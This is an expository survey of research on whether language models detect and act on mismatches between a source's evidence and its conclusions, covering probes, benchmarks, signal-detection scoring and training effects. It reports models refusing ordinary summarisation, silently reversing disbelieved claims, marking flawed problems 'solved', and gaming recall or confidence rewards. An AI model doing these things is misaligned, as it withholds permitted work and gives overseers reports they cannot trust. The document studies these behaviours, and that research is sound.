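Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier used to detect one piece of information in those numbers. Pradhan and Goley built probes for Qwen and OLMo by averaging the numbers for each of two kinds of chat, such as those with sound methods and those with unsuitable jargon, and subtracting one average from the other. They then checked whether a probe built on one scenario worked on another. If it did, the model probably represented the distinction generally instead of just reacting to particular words.

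Pradhan and Goley scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random pair of examples in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Probes for sound methods transferred well, with average scores of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for valid statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. When the models read the analyst's claim alone, the scores for valid statistics were 0.87 and 0.88. They infer that the models represent whether statistics are valid but suppress this signal when weighing several sources.

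That inference depends on an unusual scoring rule, which counted a probe that was always wrong as perfect because it still separated the two groups. For example, the probes built on public health ranked every retention example backwards, with an AUC of 0, but the average counted this as 1. Without the adjustment, the average AUCs for claims read alone would be about 0.40 in Qwen and 0.46 in OLMo, both below chance. So the probes don't show that either model had a general internal signal for impossible figures that could then be suppressed.

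Some trace of the difference also remained in the full chats. Within the retention scenario, a probe could tell OLMo's chats with impossible intervals from those with valid ones almost perfectly (0.995), though it may only have been detecting different digits.

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. To test use, the researchers applied causal tracing, which works as follows:

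1. Run the model normally and record its internal numbers and its estimate.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words that describe the analyst's methods and statistics, which changes the estimate.
3. Put back the original numbers at one layer and a few word positions, and measure how far the estimate returns to its first value.

If restoring a part brings the estimate back, that part helped to produce it. In Qwen, restoring the analyst's description mattered most in the earlier layers, while restoring the position where the model writes its answer mattered most in the later ones. The pattern was nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. The description had a strong effect when the analyst stood alone and almost none when most of the other sources agreed.

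The researchers traced Qwen's internals in all three scenarios, but OLMo's only in the retention scenario. They also made the models answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length. Qwen was least influenced by the analyst, with the same index of 0.24 for both kinds of statistics. Its internals can't explain why Opus and GPT-5.4 became more selective when prompted.

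#### What later training changed

OLMo's developers publish versions from several stages of training, so Pradhan and Goley could see when the problem arose. The index was higher for sound methods than for jargon by 0.44 after training on example answers, 0.39 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.53 and then 0.61 after two rounds of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The corresponding gaps between valid and impossible statistics were 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06.

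Reinforcement learning made the model much better at recognising a senseless method but only slightly better at discounting a senseless number. A plausible reason is that the training problems nearly always contain correct figures, so a model can earn the reward without ever discounting them.

### Models that know a source is unreliable

A model can also fail to act on what it knows about a source's reputation. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used invented documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and the anonymous forum 4chan. In one pair, the encyclopedia put an agency's budget at $11 billion and a short story put it at $9.5 billion. The prompts told the models to evaluate their sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

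In the first of three tasks, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to reply "I don't know". In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document contradicted each other. In the third, the model wrote a summary from two documents that contained different facts, and another model checked whether the summary included anything from the unreliable one. The table gives the failure rates for 4chan documents.

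| Model | Only the unreliable source had the answer | The two sources disagreed | Summary of both sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10–13% | 20–31% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1–3% | 41–54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 3–7% | 5–11% |

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that all the models could say which sources were better when asked separately, but they give no figures. The second column supports this indirectly. GPT-4o and o3 usually rejected a number from 4chan when a reputable source gave another, but almost always repeated it when no other number was available. They used the source's reputation to choose between answers, but not to decide whether to give one at all.

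The researchers also conclude that reasoning models did much better on all three tasks, but their tables show a clear advantage only when the sources disagreed. On the first task, o3 was no better than GPT-4o. When writing summaries, o3 used the unreliable source more often than GPT-4o did for 11 of the 12 pairs of sources.

Gemini's reasoning on one summary shows how a warning can get lost. The reasoning included a note that fan fiction is creative writing and should be used with caution. A draft then mentioned that the agency might run grant programmes, a detail found only in the story, and the final summary named one of them.

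The prompt's wording may have contributed to the failures on the first task. The models could have read "less trustworthy" as a comparison, and no other document in that task had an answer. This matters for ordinary summarising, where a person typically supplies one article and the prompt contains no better account.

Passing this test also differs from noticing a mismatch between a source's evidence and its framing. A model could pass by looking only at the web address, and that model would accept an overstated conclusion from a respected journal.

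### Weak trials and confident answers

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts who had judged the quality of medical evidence. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compared with the same outcome with another. Models could answer that it was higher, lower or the same, that the effect was uncertain, or that there were not enough data. They received the studies behind the review but not the review itself.

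The best of the 25 models, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62% of the questions. The best clinician, working under a time limit, scored below 75%. Models did worst when the reviewers had judged an effect uncertain, and became more accurate as the reviewers' certainty in the evidence rose. Models trained to reason did not consistently do better than the others.

One question was whether starting HIV drugs early raises the risk of a dangerous immune reaction in people with HIV and a fungal infection. One study found no significant difference and the other found a higher risk, so the model answered "higher". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases, the confidence intervals were wide, and the reaction is hard to diagnose objectively, yet the assessors knew which treatment patients had received.

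Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism. The answers fit that description, but the benchmark can't show whether a model failed to notice the weaknesses or noticed them and answered confidently anyway. Some weaknesses were probably not visible to the models, because only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full and an abstract often doesn't mention whether the assessors knew which treatment each participant had received.

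The annotators also recorded "no difference" in the answer key when reviewers wrote that there was "no significant difference". That distinction matters for the fulvestrant abstract. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove equality, but a careful model that answered "uncertain effect" for that reason would be marked wrong.

A second prompt made the models summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on how certain the evidence was, and DeepSeek V3 did much worse than with the basic prompt. Grading the evidence evidently did not ensure that the models used it well.

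### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that nobody asked the models to object. In the chats, the assistant's stated role was to help combine estimates, and it had to return one number and a brief explanation. Opus and GPT-5.4 became more selective when the prompt made checking part of the task. Spin also influenced models less when Yun and colleagues asked them to detect it before rating a treatment.

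*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gives a clear example of a task keeping models from acting on a flaw they have spotted. Yang and Wang gave models mechanics problems, some physically impossible, without warning that any might be flawed. Three recent models failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw and solved a corrected version, but still marked the original as "solved". A program that collected only the final label would have missed the flaw, even though the full reply described it. The researchers later gave four models "flawed" as an answer option and asked them to explain the defect. Three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three solved fewer of the valid ones.

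This can't be the whole explanation, because Ahdritz and Kleiman did tell the models to discard weak sources, and most still used them.

Another possibility is that the models have the skill but nothing in the text triggers it. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this by adding statements unsupported by the source text to questions, mostly school mathematics problems. Models flagged the statements 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they were useful for working out an answer than when they were not. In one case, a model flagged the lack of financial information about an item, but when the question included an invented price for that item, it used the price without comment.

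A model notices a missing number because it can't finish the calculation without one, but it can finish with a false number. An unsupported conclusion in an abstract may escape notice for the same reason, since it gives a summariser the sentence it needs. Madiraju accepts that the models may have taken the premises as given, as a student does with an exam question, because the prompts didn't tell them to reject false ones.

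Results from *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also suggest that models can find flaws they don't normally report. Models checked chains of reasoning, some of which were missing a step. They caught 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, while wrongly flagging 20% of the sound chains in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised the detection rate to 90%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 50%.

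Pradhan and Goley favour a third explanation, that models treat the style of careful analysis as proof of quality. Unlike a missing trigger, this would explain the cases in which a model questioned a figure but still relied on the source. It also fits the strong internal signal for sound methods. But the models were responding to more than style. An analyst with records on 2,400 accounts has better evidence than a partner with a hunch. The misprinted interval doesn't make those records worthless, and the 75% could still be right, so a model that doubts the interval but leans towards the analyst may be behaving sensibly.

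All three explanations are probably partly right. The missing trigger best fits the public health chats, where Opus and Sonnet almost never questioned a correlation they nearly always criticised in isolation. Trust in the apparent method better explains the retention chats in which a model voiced doubts and then set them aside.

The fulvestrant abstract would be a stricter test of that last case. The analyst's estimate can be sound even if its interval is faulty, but "at least as effective" depends on what the interval rules out. If a model notices that the interval allows for a 14% higher rate of progression, the quality of the underlying data doesn't justify repeating the conclusion.

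## How to score criticism without rewarding constant suspicion

Rewarding models for every mismatch they flag might encourage them to act on the flaws they can recognise, but a model can then do well by flagging everything. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models wrongly confirm where a photograph was taken, describes how a model that always answers "no" is right about every false location, even if it can't tell one place from another. A useful score has to separate how well a model distinguishes mismatches from sound claims from how willing it is to object in general.

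### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have long separated the two with signal detection theory. Suppose a model has some degree of suspicion about each source and flags the source when its suspicion passes a threshold. If H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity is the distance between the model's average suspicion of mismatches and its average suspicion of sound claims, and it is 0 if the model flags both equally often. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the model flags readily, and a positive c means that it tends not to flag.

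The first two rows of the table are invented. The others use rates reported earlier, from Li and colleagues' study of misleading news previews and from *Critical or Compliant?*, in which models looked for missing steps in chains of reasoning.

| Model or prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to nearly everything | 95% | 90% | 0.36 | −1.46 |
| Objects selectively | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
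| News previews, Qwen3-VL 8B | 42% | 5% | 1.44 | 0.92 |
| News previews, same model with thinking | 71% | 32% | 1.02 | −0.04 |
| Missing steps, general prompt | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Missing steps, prompt listing error types | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Missing steps, prompt aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

Scoring hits alone would put the first model 25 percentage points above the second, even though the first can barely tell mismatches from sound claims. In the real results, thinking raised Qwen's hit rate and, slightly, its accuracy, but lowered its sensitivity. Listing the types of error made models much better at finding missing steps, while the prompt aimed at omissions mostly made them more likely to object.

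Two models can also have similar accuracy but opposite faults. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models use a tool at the right times. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), which is the average of their accuracy on cases where they should use the tool and cases where they shouldn't. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. A developer would need to get Gemma to use the tool more often and Phi to use it less.

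Dong and colleagues also shifted the criterion of several models by adding a pattern to their internal activity. In four models they made the shift permanent through training, and sensitivity did not change significantly. A developer could therefore make a model much more critical without improving its judgement.

These formulas assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which a single pair of rates can't confirm. They also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually handle this by adding half a case to the counts, which makes d′ unreliable in small tests.

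Moving the threshold can't fix a model that ranks cases in the wrong order. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether people or AI had written German texts, and found that their answers often ranked the texts this way. Such a model has a negative d′, so if it were looking for mismatches, it would flag sound claims more often than unsound ones at any threshold.

### How often a flag is right

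A reader who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This depends on the two rates and on the share of sources that contain a mismatch, p:

share of flags that are right = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The table applies this to 1,000 sources and a model with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. The 57% comes from Khan and colleagues, who found spin in that share of abstracts for cardiovascular trials with a nonsignificant main result. The 23% is the lowest possible rate for all the trials they started with. The 5% is an invented figure for a collection of mostly sound sources.

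| Sources with a mismatch | Mismatches flagged | Sound sources flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 23% | 184 | 77 | 70% |
| 57% | 456 | 43 | 91% |

The model is equally good in every row, but its flags are nearly always right in the last row and usually wrong in the first. A test in which half the abstracts are spun will therefore make flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

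When mismatches are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct far more than catching the remaining mismatches does. If 5% of sources contain a mismatch, catching every one would raise that share only from 30% to 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 68%.

### When a flag is worth raising

Suppose a false alarm costs a and a miss costs b, and that after reading the source, a model puts the probability of a mismatch at p. If it flags the source, the expected cost is (1 − p)a, because the flag does harm only if the source is sound. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pb. Flagging is cheaper when:

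(1 − p)a < pb, which means p > a/(a + b)

If a false alarm and a missed mismatch are equally bad, the model should flag anything more likely than not to be a mismatch. An author checking a draft loses perhaps a minute to a false alarm, but a missed flaw could end up in print. If a miss is therefore four times as bad, the model should flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being a mismatch. A patient might dismiss a useful treatment because of an unfair warning, so a false alarm could be four times as bad as a miss, which would raise the threshold to 80%.

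The probability should also reflect how common mismatches are in that kind of source. Suppose the selective model from the first table, with a d′ of 1.81, reads 1,000 sources, 5% of which contain a mismatch, and both kinds of mistake count equally. It misses 15 mismatches and raises 95 false alarms, for a total of 110 mistakes. A model that never flagged anything would make only 50. The selective model would make the fewest mistakes, about 44, if it flagged only 23% of mismatches and 0.6% of sound sources. If 57% of sources contained a mismatch, it would do best by flagging 86% of mismatches and 23% of sound sources.

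Models may not make this adjustment well. When Laubrock told models what share of texts came from AI, those not trained as assistants changed their answers too little, while most of those trained as assistants changed them too much. If assistants react the same way when judging sources, a prompt saying that half of all abstracts contain spin could make them far too suspicious.

### Why rewarding caught flaws leads to flagging everything

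Suppose a model earns one point for each mismatch it correctly flags, and nothing else affects its score. If a source has probability p of containing a mismatch, flagging the source earns p points on average, and not flagging it earns zero. Since p is never negative, flagging every source never lowers the model's expected score.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to critique answers and rewarded it for recall, the share of human critics' points that its critique covered. The model learned to write too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers also tried F1, which counts precision as well as recall, but after long training the model started repeating identical criticisms.

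The simplest fix is to penalize false alarms. If a hit earns b points and a false alarm loses a points, flagging raises the expected score only when p is above a/(a + b), the same threshold as before. *ReCrit* (2026) uses a fuller version for models that reconsider their answers to science questions. The model earns a large reward for correcting a wrong answer and a smaller one for keeping a right answer. It gets a large penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one and a small penalty for leaving a wrong answer alone. An equivalent scheme for summaries would also reward the model for accepting a sound claim, so that not flagging a claim wouldn't always count as a failure.

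A developer who uses such a scheme has to choose the costs in advance, though, and an author and a patient need different thresholds. The alternative is to have the model state a probability q that the source contains a mismatch, and to score the probability itself. A scoring rule is "proper" if a model gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. The Brier score, one of the proper rules that *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes for training language models, is a penalty of (q − y)², where y is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a sound source. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is:

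p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Suppose a model assigns probability q to a mismatch between a source's evidence and its framing, and the true probability is p. If the penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 for a mismatch, 0 otherwise), the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the average penalty is lowest when q equals p. For example, if a source has a 30% chance of containing a mismatch, a model that is always suspicious and predicts 100% gets an average penalty of 0.70, while a prediction of 0% gets 0.30 and a prediction of 30% gets 0.21.

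*SanSi* (2026) achieves nearly the same thing with a small change to an ordinary reward. If a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it does best by putting all its confidence in one option. *SanSi* subtracts the probability the model assigned to its answer, so confident mistakes score lower than hesitant ones. On average, this pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score.

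A low penalty under proper scoring doesn't show that a model can detect mismatches. In a collection where 5% of sources contain a mismatch, a model that always predicts 5% gets an average penalty of only 0.0475 without reading anything. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) similarly notes that a model can be perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, and still have no sensitivity. Developers should therefore also report d′ and compare the model's penalty with that of a model that always predicts the overall rate.

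The guarantee can also fail when developers combine a proper rule with other rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines schemes that add a reward for correct answers, which can depend on the stated confidence, and reports that models gamed their confidence in practice. The people running the test should choose which claims the model assesses, because a model that chose its own could pick only the obvious ones.

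### Building the test

Matched pairs of questions can make constant suspicion useless if the questions are nearly identical but have different right answers. Dong and colleagues used everyday objects, asking whether a humidifier or an industrial dehumidifier would help in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Each tool helps in only one of the rooms, so a model can't do well by always approving of humidifiers or always saying no.

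A similar set of four could use the fulvestrant trial. Suppose the researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 1.10 in advance, so a rate of progression up to 10% higher would be acceptable. The hazard ratio is 0.92 in both columns, but the second trial has about 2,200 patients instead of 400, which narrows the confidence interval.

| Conclusion | Interval from 0.74 to 1.14 | Interval from 0.84 to 1.01 |
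|---|---|---|
| The trial shows that fulvestrant is not unacceptably worse | Flag | Accept |
| The trial leaves open whether fulvestrant is unacceptably worse | Accept | Flag |

A model that objects to everything has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100% here, and one that objects only to confident conclusions scores 50% on both. Neither shows any sensitivity. The top right cell matters most because it contains a strongly worded claim that the evidence supports. The test should include many such cases, including press releases from companies whose products worked.

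Scoring also needs clean controls, which are ordinary sources that nobody has altered. Edited texts can have awkward sentences or other traces that a model could learn to recognise. Experts would have to check the controls first, since published papers often contain real mismatches between evidence and framing.

The wording of the question can also affect the results. Dong and colleagues asked some questions in reverse, such as whether using a tool would be a mistake. For four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No". Testers could likewise ask both whether the evidence supports a conclusion and whether it fails to support it.

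Asking a model to fact-check a claim may itself lead it to expect an error. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) describes a model that followed 85.6% of the written justifications for rejecting a claim but only 26.6% of those for accepting one. The researchers suspect that it had learned to expect checked claims to be false. They also note that removing words that gave away the verdict left the supporting justifications with fewer clues. A good test would include plain summary requests as well as requests to check the source.

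Finally, only a specific flag should earn credit. For the top left cell, the model would have to say that the interval extends past the margin. A remark about the small sample might be fair, but it would earn nothing without an explanation of why this conclusion fails.

### Reversing the political or commercial direction

A model could pass all of these tests and still criticize one side more harshly. To check, researchers can reverse who benefits from a finding. For example, one version of a report might claim that a minimum-wage rise cut employment, based on a survey too small to show it, while a second version claims that the rise increased employment, with the numbers reversed. For a drug trial, researchers can swap the names of the drugs or replace a company's name with a public agency's.

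Suppose a model flags 84% of mismatches and 31% of sound claims in left-wing reports, but 69% and 16% in right-wing ones. Its sensitivity is 1.49 for both, while its criterion is −0.25 for left-wing reports and 0.25 for right-wing ones. The model distinguishes mismatches from sound claims equally well in both, but it flags claims in left-wing reports on weaker evidence of a mismatch.

Reversal works best when both versions are initially plausible, because a report that smoking prevents cancer deserves more doubt than its opposite. A company's interest in a result is a fair reason to look harder for missing data, but it doesn't change whether a reported interval supports the reported conclusion.

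AI companies already use paired tests to measure political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as requests to defend Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures:

- Even-handedness, meaning that both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.
- Opposing perspectives, meaning that an answer acknowledges the other side.
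- Refusals to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for newer models reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, when tested without the instructions Anthropic uses in its app. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%.

Claude graded its own answers in the 2025 test. GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85% of pairs. Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, since they may make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer hadn't engaged with the request.

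OpenAI varied the tone of the question as well as its politics. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded answers for five faults:

1. Dismissing the user's view.
2. Amplifying the user's stance.
3. Stating political opinions as the model's own.
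4. Covering one side more than another.
5. Refusing without good reason.

Models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones, especially angry questions with a liberal slant. Even OpenAI's own model answers didn't get a perfect score, so testers can use their score as a realistic standard for comparison.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that this figure is low partly because slanted political questions are rare. If one response in 1,000 involved such a question, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 10% of those responses.

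The paired prompts, the changes in tone and the checks with several graders would be useful for testing criticism of sources. For example, a model should reach the same verdict on a report whether the user asks neutrally or calls it garbage. But these tests measure whether a model treats two sides alike, so a model would pass if it endorsed both minimum-wage reports or rejected both. The tests therefore also need, for each direction, one version whose evidence supports its conclusion and one whose evidence doesn't.

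Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives would be a poor fit for testing selective criticism because it gives credit for qualifications. Such a test should penalise a model for adding a "however" to a claim that the evidence fully supports. OpenAI left web search out of its test, so its results don't cover how ChatGPT chooses sources or presents what they say.

### Judges that give credit for vague complaints

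Large tests usually rely on another model to judge whether a flag names the right problem, and that model can be too generous. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six judges for this in *Beyond Imitation*. They had their reviewing system write about unaltered versions of 26 papers, then asked each judge whether the text had caught each of 130 contradictions that could have been planted in them. Because none had been planted, the correct answer was always no.

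The system wrote an ordinary review and a more detailed outline of each paper. The table shows how often the judges wrongly gave credit.

| Judge | Outlines | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| o3 | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In one case, the contradiction would have removed a scaling factor from an equation. The outline of the untouched paper, which still had the factor, included a complaint about a "logical inconsistency" in the paper's reasons for using it. GPT-4.1 gave the outline credit in every run because the complaint was about the right topic, even though the outline never said the factor was missing.

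These mistakes mostly affected the outlines, which covered more of each paper and so had more chances to mention the relevant topic. For ordinary reviews, most of the judges were nearly perfect, but small error rates can add up. The main experiment in *Beyond Imitation* counts a contradiction as found if any of four reviews catches it. If the judge's mistakes were independent, a system that found nothing could have scored about 25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Teo and colleagues used o3, which would have given such a system less than 1%.

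A strict judge makes the opposite mistake of failing to credit valid criticism. In 50 reviews that had caught the contradiction, o3 recognised this 86.8% of the time, so its scores would somewhat understate a good reviewer's performance.

The judges that Zhang and colleagues used for flawed figures were also too lenient. A test of selective criticism should therefore include error-free controls for both the judge and the model. If a judge gives credit for catching errors that aren't there, it will favour models that criticise everything.

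### Forethought's proposals for readers and developers

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), from a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, proposes tools that would bring this kind of criticism to ordinary readers. One is "rhetoric highlighting", a layer over web pages and documents that marks unsupported claims, misleading citations and emotionally loaded language. It might work as follows:

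1. Split the text into the claims it states or implies.
2. Retrieve the relevant passages from cited works, along with other background.
3. Run classifiers for different kinds of problem.
4. Estimate how serious each problem is.
5. Choose which ones to show, based on their severity, how clearly the tool can explain them, and whether it has already flagged the same thing.

Readers could see a one-line explanation, open the evidence or hide whole categories of flag. Authors could use the same tool on their drafts.

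Forethought estimates the cost of checking each sentence for someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences per page. Five model calls per sentence, at 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per call, come to 3 million tokens an hour. At 2025 prices, that was at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. The checks could still be worthwhile for important documents, or for articles whose many readers share one set of flags.

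False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Those 30 pages contain 600 sentences. If 5% of them have a real problem, and the tool catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the reader gets 24 correct flags and 57 wrong ones every hour. Step 5 is therefore essential, and the tool would have to leave out most of its weaker suspicions.

Some evidence suggests that highlighting can teach readers to spot bias. Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, gave 214 people short political statements with one of six bias indicators or none. The participants then marked biased words in new statements without help. Those who had seen biased phrases highlighted did significantly better than the group without an indicator. But readers were worse at spotting bias in statements that matched their own politics, and this had a stronger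 effect than any indicator. Experts chose the highlighted words, so the study doesn't show how a model's mistakes would affect readers. Noticing loaded words is also different from noticing that a calmly worded conclusion doesn't follow from its data.

The other relevant proposal is a public set of "epistemic virtue evals", which test whether AI systems are honest, clear and fair. Forethought suggests using proper scoring rules for stated probabilities and flip tests, which swap the company, ideology or user's opinion in an otherwise identical question. It would also penalise hedging that obscures a model's position, which would discourage a summariser from quietly toning down every claim.

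In the proposed "pedantic mode", a grader would list every claim a careful reader could take the model to be making and check each one against sources. "Fulvestrant was at least as effective" would fail if the grader checked it against the trial's results, but could pass if the grader treated the abstract's conclusion as the source. "The authors concluded that fulvestrant was at least as effective" would pass either way, but most readers would probably still believe the conclusion, so the model would still need to flag the problem with it.

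Forethought presents these as sketches and hasn't tested them. It also suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time, so that developers can't train models to pass one particular test.

### Whether a summary should contain criticism nobody asked for

People who ask for a summary may just want to know what a source says. An editor deciding what to cover or a student preparing for a debate needs the author's argument, and comments from the model could get in the way. Peters and Chin-Yee take this view by treating the original text as the standard for a summary. The model may also be wrong, particularly if it has seen only the abstract and the full paper answers its objection.

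This is more delicate with political sources. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to "generally avoid unsolicited judgment or persuasion". If a model points out that a report's survey is too small, supporters of the report's conclusion may take that as a political opinion, even though it isn't one. They would be right to object if the model pointed out such flaws more often in one side's sources.

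The argument for pointing out a flaw unasked is that readers can't ask about a flaw they don't know exists, and many will never open the source. A faithful summary that omits the flaw also repeats the source's spin. Anthropic's guidelines call for accurate and comprehensive answers, which could reasonably include mentioning a serious problem with the central claim.

The model has more reason to speak up when the mismatch affects the headline claim and is visible in the text. The threshold a/(a + b) can balance the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed problems. When someone asks whether a study is sound, a false alarm does little harm, so the model can mention fairly uncertain problems. When someone asks only for a summary, an unfair criticism does more harm, so the model should be much more confident before adding one. It should also keep the criticism separate from the summary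 so that readers can tell the authors' view from the model's.

The criticism also has to be clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) concludes in its subtitle that models respond to false statements "ambiguously and ineffectively". A vague caution at the end of a summary would annoy the editor and do little to help the patient. One specific sentence, like the example flag for the fulvestrant abstract, would be enough.

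## Training models to criticise selectively

Prompts can make some models more selective, but someone has to write the prompt each time, and the most effective ones named the kind of flaw to look for. Training could make a model criticise selectively by default when it summarises. It can also make a model less selective, and some common kinds of training probably do.

### What ordinary training teaches

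Developers usually train scientific summarisers to produce a paper's original abstract from its body. If the abstract contains spin, the model learns to include it too.

In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) raise this concern and test whether training on better abstracts produces better summarisers. They collected 1.88 million biomedical papers and scored 10,000 of the abstracts with four automatic measures, most of which estimate how well the body of the paper supports the abstract. The scores varied widely, and which abstracts counted as good often depended on the measure.

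The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on different selections from a pool of 100,000 papers. After training on the 5,000 abstracts that scored best on a measure called AlignScore, the model wrote summaries that averaged 0.883 on that measure, compared with 0.828 after training on all 100,000. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used AlignScore both to choose the abstracts and to grade the summaries. But scores also rose from 0.935 to 0.957 on a second measure, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each sentence for errors.

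Nobody checked whether the selected abstracts contained less spin. The measures compare an abstract with the rest of the paper, including the discussion but not the tables and figures, which the researchers had removed. An abstract therefore scores well if the discussion repeats its overclaim. Such repetition is common in medicine. In the cardiovascular trials that Khan and colleagues studied, spin was even more frequent in the main texts than in the abstracts. This kind of filter removes abstracts that disagree with their papers, but it may keep those whose authors overclaimed throughout.

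Later stages of training can create a different problem, in which the model changes claims that it disbelieves. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents. In each pair, one document reported a claim that models generally accept and the other reported a conflicting claim, each as the conclusion of a large study. The documents were otherwise identical. The researchers asked models to summarise both and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer.

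After training on example answers, the open model Tulu-3 70B was faithful to the agreeable documents 4.2 percentage points more often than to the disagreeable ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then widened the gap to 31.2 points. On documents about health, science and social bias, the share of summaries that reversed a disagreeable claim without saying so rose from 6% to 47%, while the share that hedged rose only from 2% to 5%.

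Other models failed differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarise 47% of these disagreeable documents and reversed only 1%, while Gemma-3 27B added a separate disclaimer to 24%. When Claude reasoned before summarising, it faithfully reported only 42% of the claims it should have agreed with. Zahraei and colleagues think it had begun treating correct but surprising claims as suspect.

Both documents in a pair contain the same evidence, so a model that judged only the evidence would treat them alike. These models' responses depended on whether they believed the conclusion. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to correct this either, since Pradhan and Goley found that it barely improved OLMo's handling of impossible statistics.

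### Early critics that found and invented flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned models to imitate written critiques of summaries. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that people had deliberately made misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers' measurements suggested that even large models could detect some flaws that they did not, or could not, describe.

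OpenAI's later model CriticGPT looked for bugs in answers from other models. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The researchers could adjust this trade-off by changing a penalty on critique length, but they could not say which balance was best. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but also reported more trivial or invented problems.

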